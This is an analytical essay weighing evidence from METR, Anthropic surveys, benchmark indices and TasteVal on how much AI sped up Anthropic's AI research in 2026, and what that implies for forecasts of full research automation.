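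Employees' estimates of their own productivity are also hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a real fourfold speedup would be as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The post calls a speedup that large very unlikely.

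People can also work much faster without producing much more value. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. An example from Anthropic suggests why. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic lists this among jobs that nobody would have done otherwise, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

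Surveys like these may exaggerate the speedup. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Studies that measure the work directly can underestimate the speedup. In February, METR (2026) reported that its study of software developers was missing many of the tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most, so the speedup it measured was probably a lower bound.

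### How METR arrived at a doubling

Benchmark scores are closer to what matters, because they measure the models the research produces. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, and on 5 November published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

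The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation works roughly like this:

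1. Give each Claude model an index score based on its benchmark results.
2. Date each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This puts models that the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.
3. Compare the slope of the scores after October 2025 with the slope before.

The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that redraws METR's graph, gives the later slope as about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15.

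The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make comparing them misleading.

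The estimate also depends on which Claude models are included. With only the public ones, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the newer internal models rule that out, and that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Part of the jump may have come from the model's size. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computing than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, and that later models could return to a slower pace.

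The evidence that AI has sped up AI research somewhat is fairly good, but it's hard to tell from the public data whether research is going 1.5 times or twice as fast.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR had better evidence than the index. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen the redacted evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

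Brinsa describes one case in which the public got a different impression than the evaluators did. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was also just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the real figure could plausibly be above two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

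Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI has sped up its research. It is preparing to sell shares, so it benefits from looking fast. But its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and crossing that threshold would be awkward. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

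METR also disclosed its own potential conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access.

### What an index of benchmarks can measure

METR measures progress with a set of benchmarks, so a steeper slope shows faster improvement at tasks that somebody has specified and can grade. Lorica (2026) likewise says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

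How much an index appears to accelerate could depend heavily on its mix of tasks. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. Suppose, for simplicity, that coding and agent tasks make up 70% of an index and everything else 30%. If progress on coding and agent tasks becomes 2.4 times as fast and progress on the rest continues at the same rate, the index rises 0.7 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.98 times as fast, which is nearly double.

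Todd prefers Anthropic's index for tracking a feedback loop, because coding agents would drive one. That is sensible, but the index's emphasis on coding makes it worse evidence that models are improving faster at everything.

Forecasting AI Futures says Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index relative to Epoch's independent evaluations. Scores on several of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

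METR's time horizon, a different measure, also points to acceleration. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Anthropic reports that the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which is 1.75 times as fast. But in Anthropic's own examples, the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show that the apparent trend can easily change with the starting point.

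### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Models could be improving faster for reasons other than AI's help with research. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the original pace, and hiring, better organisation and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2.

The 80% is a judgment rather than a calculated figure. Cotra says Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, but some of the reasoning is public. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably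 the biggest cause. dprkay counts two of the 11 quoted researchers as mentioning hiring, while a third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the first ones appeared in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so their arrival can't easily explain why Anthropic sped up again a year later, although better ways of training them might.

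Cotra calculates how much help researchers would need for overall progress to double. Capability depends on both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the software, and Cotra assumes that only software progress has sped up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double to four units while computing still contributes one, software has to contribute three.

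Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling software progress through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes.

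The same simple model gives very different results across METR's range. The last column of this table shows the smallest share of research work that AI would have to speed up, according to Amdahl's law, even if it cut the time for that share to zero.

| Overall pace | Software progress | Research labour | Share of the work AI must speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 61% |
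| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 69% |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 89% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 96% |

Under Amdahl's law, if coding takes 40% of researchers' time, faster coding isn't enough for any row in the table. But Amdahl's law may be too strict. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, the first row would need about ten times as much code, which is close to the eightfold rise at Anthropic. The row for a doubling would need about 240 times as much.

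The ordinary-engineering account is therefore consistent with a pace of 1.3 but hard to reconcile with a pace of 2, which would require agents to help with most of what researchers do, including planning experiments and interpreting results. Hiring could explain part of the faster pace, as could a shift of computing towards capability experiments. METR couldn't rule out such a shift because Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety.

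In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this closely matches the tenfold estimate. This is weak confirmation, because staff voted with emoji reactions and the estimate could have been anywhere from 2.6 to 25. Still, the report surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

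Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI research was showing diminishing returns, and critics objected to the axes his argument relied on. The axes matter because the same history can show both acceleration and diminishing returns. If nine times the labour doubles the pace, progress plotted against time curves upwards, even though each extra hour of labour adds less than the one before. Cotra's estimate already includes diminishing returns, which is why it is so high.

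### Whether agents have research judgment

A large labour speedup is more believable if agents can choose experiments as well as run them. Anthropic's project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one scored methods by how much of a performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents, which chose their own hypotheses, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

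Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment on individual research decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone in an unhelpful direction, then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the person's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

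The person had done badly in those moments. On 127 others where the person's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. With success rates of 64% on poor choices and 20% on strong ones, more than two thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be poor before Claude's suggestion was usually better. Claude could still help researchers who make far fewer poor decisions, as long as they can tell which of its suggestions to take.

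Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) separates judgment from engineering more cleanly. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, either a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran the experiments for both, so neither could gain an advantage from better code. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. If the best expert attempt needed 230 GPU-hours to reach a result, the model would need about 100.

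The best human attempt is a hard standard for the model to meet, because the best of several attempts is usually partly due to luck. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. By that trend, the best model nine months earlier was less than a third as efficient as the experts. This result is the strongest published evidence against the view that agents contribute only engineering.

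The "shadow evaluations" of August 2026, the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites, had very different results. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected the work of an older model, which had shown poor research judgment.

The model's age could explain much of the difference, since the *TasteVal* results improved so quickly. The grading could also explain some of it, because measuring compute efficiency requires a result that everyone can recognise, whereas a paper's author also judges whether an answer is interesting and whether the evidence supports it. A lab could separate the two explanations by giving Opus 5.5 the same kind of unpublished questions. If authors still rejected its work, good judgment on scored tasks would have carried over poorly to research without a score.

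METR's findings inside Anthropic fall between these results. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. But researchers described "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### From a faster pace to a forecast

If AI has doubled the pace of AI research, the pace could level off or keep rising, and only a continued rise would lead to an intelligence explosion. Cotra's argument about easy discoveries suggests that even maintaining the doubled pace takes some feedback. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab has to increase its research labour faster and faster to keep progress at double the old rate. The number of human researchers is growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply more of the labour every month. A year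 of steady progress at the doubled pace would mean that better models were already helping to develop the next ones.

This is good evidence for a feedback loop if AI is the main cause and if discoveries get harder that quickly, but it doesn't establish that the loop will speed up. dprkay reads the graph as showing a pace about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026, reaching 2 times only recently. That would mean the pace is rising, but the error bars are wide enough to fit a straight line. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

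The loop could also be real but narrow, since better coding agents and better experiment design are enough to speed up AI research, even if the resulting models get no better at running a restaurant. To find out, METR would need to measure progress over the same two periods on work that labs don't train for, using expert judgment or real outcomes to assess it. If the pace of that progress had also doubled, the acceleration would be hard to dismiss as faster progress on benchmarks.

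Forecasts depend heavily on whether the pace of AI research stays at a steady faster rate or keeps rising. Suppose full automation of AI research needs ten more years of progress at the old rate, counting from October 2026. It would arrive in 2034 at a steady 1.3 times that rate, and in 2031 at a steady 2 times. If the pace were 2 times the old rate in the first year, 4 times in the second and 8 times in the third, it would arrive in the spring of 2029. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which the acceleration compounds, is even faster and reaches superintelligence within a year.

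In Patel's November debate, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. He also gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. If progress held steady at twice the old rate, the years until 2040 would contain about 27 years' worth of progress at the old rate. It is easier to believe that so much progress is still needed if models also have to learn thousands of jobs from slow experience outside the lab than if the remaining work is mostly AI research of the kind that *TasteVal* scores.
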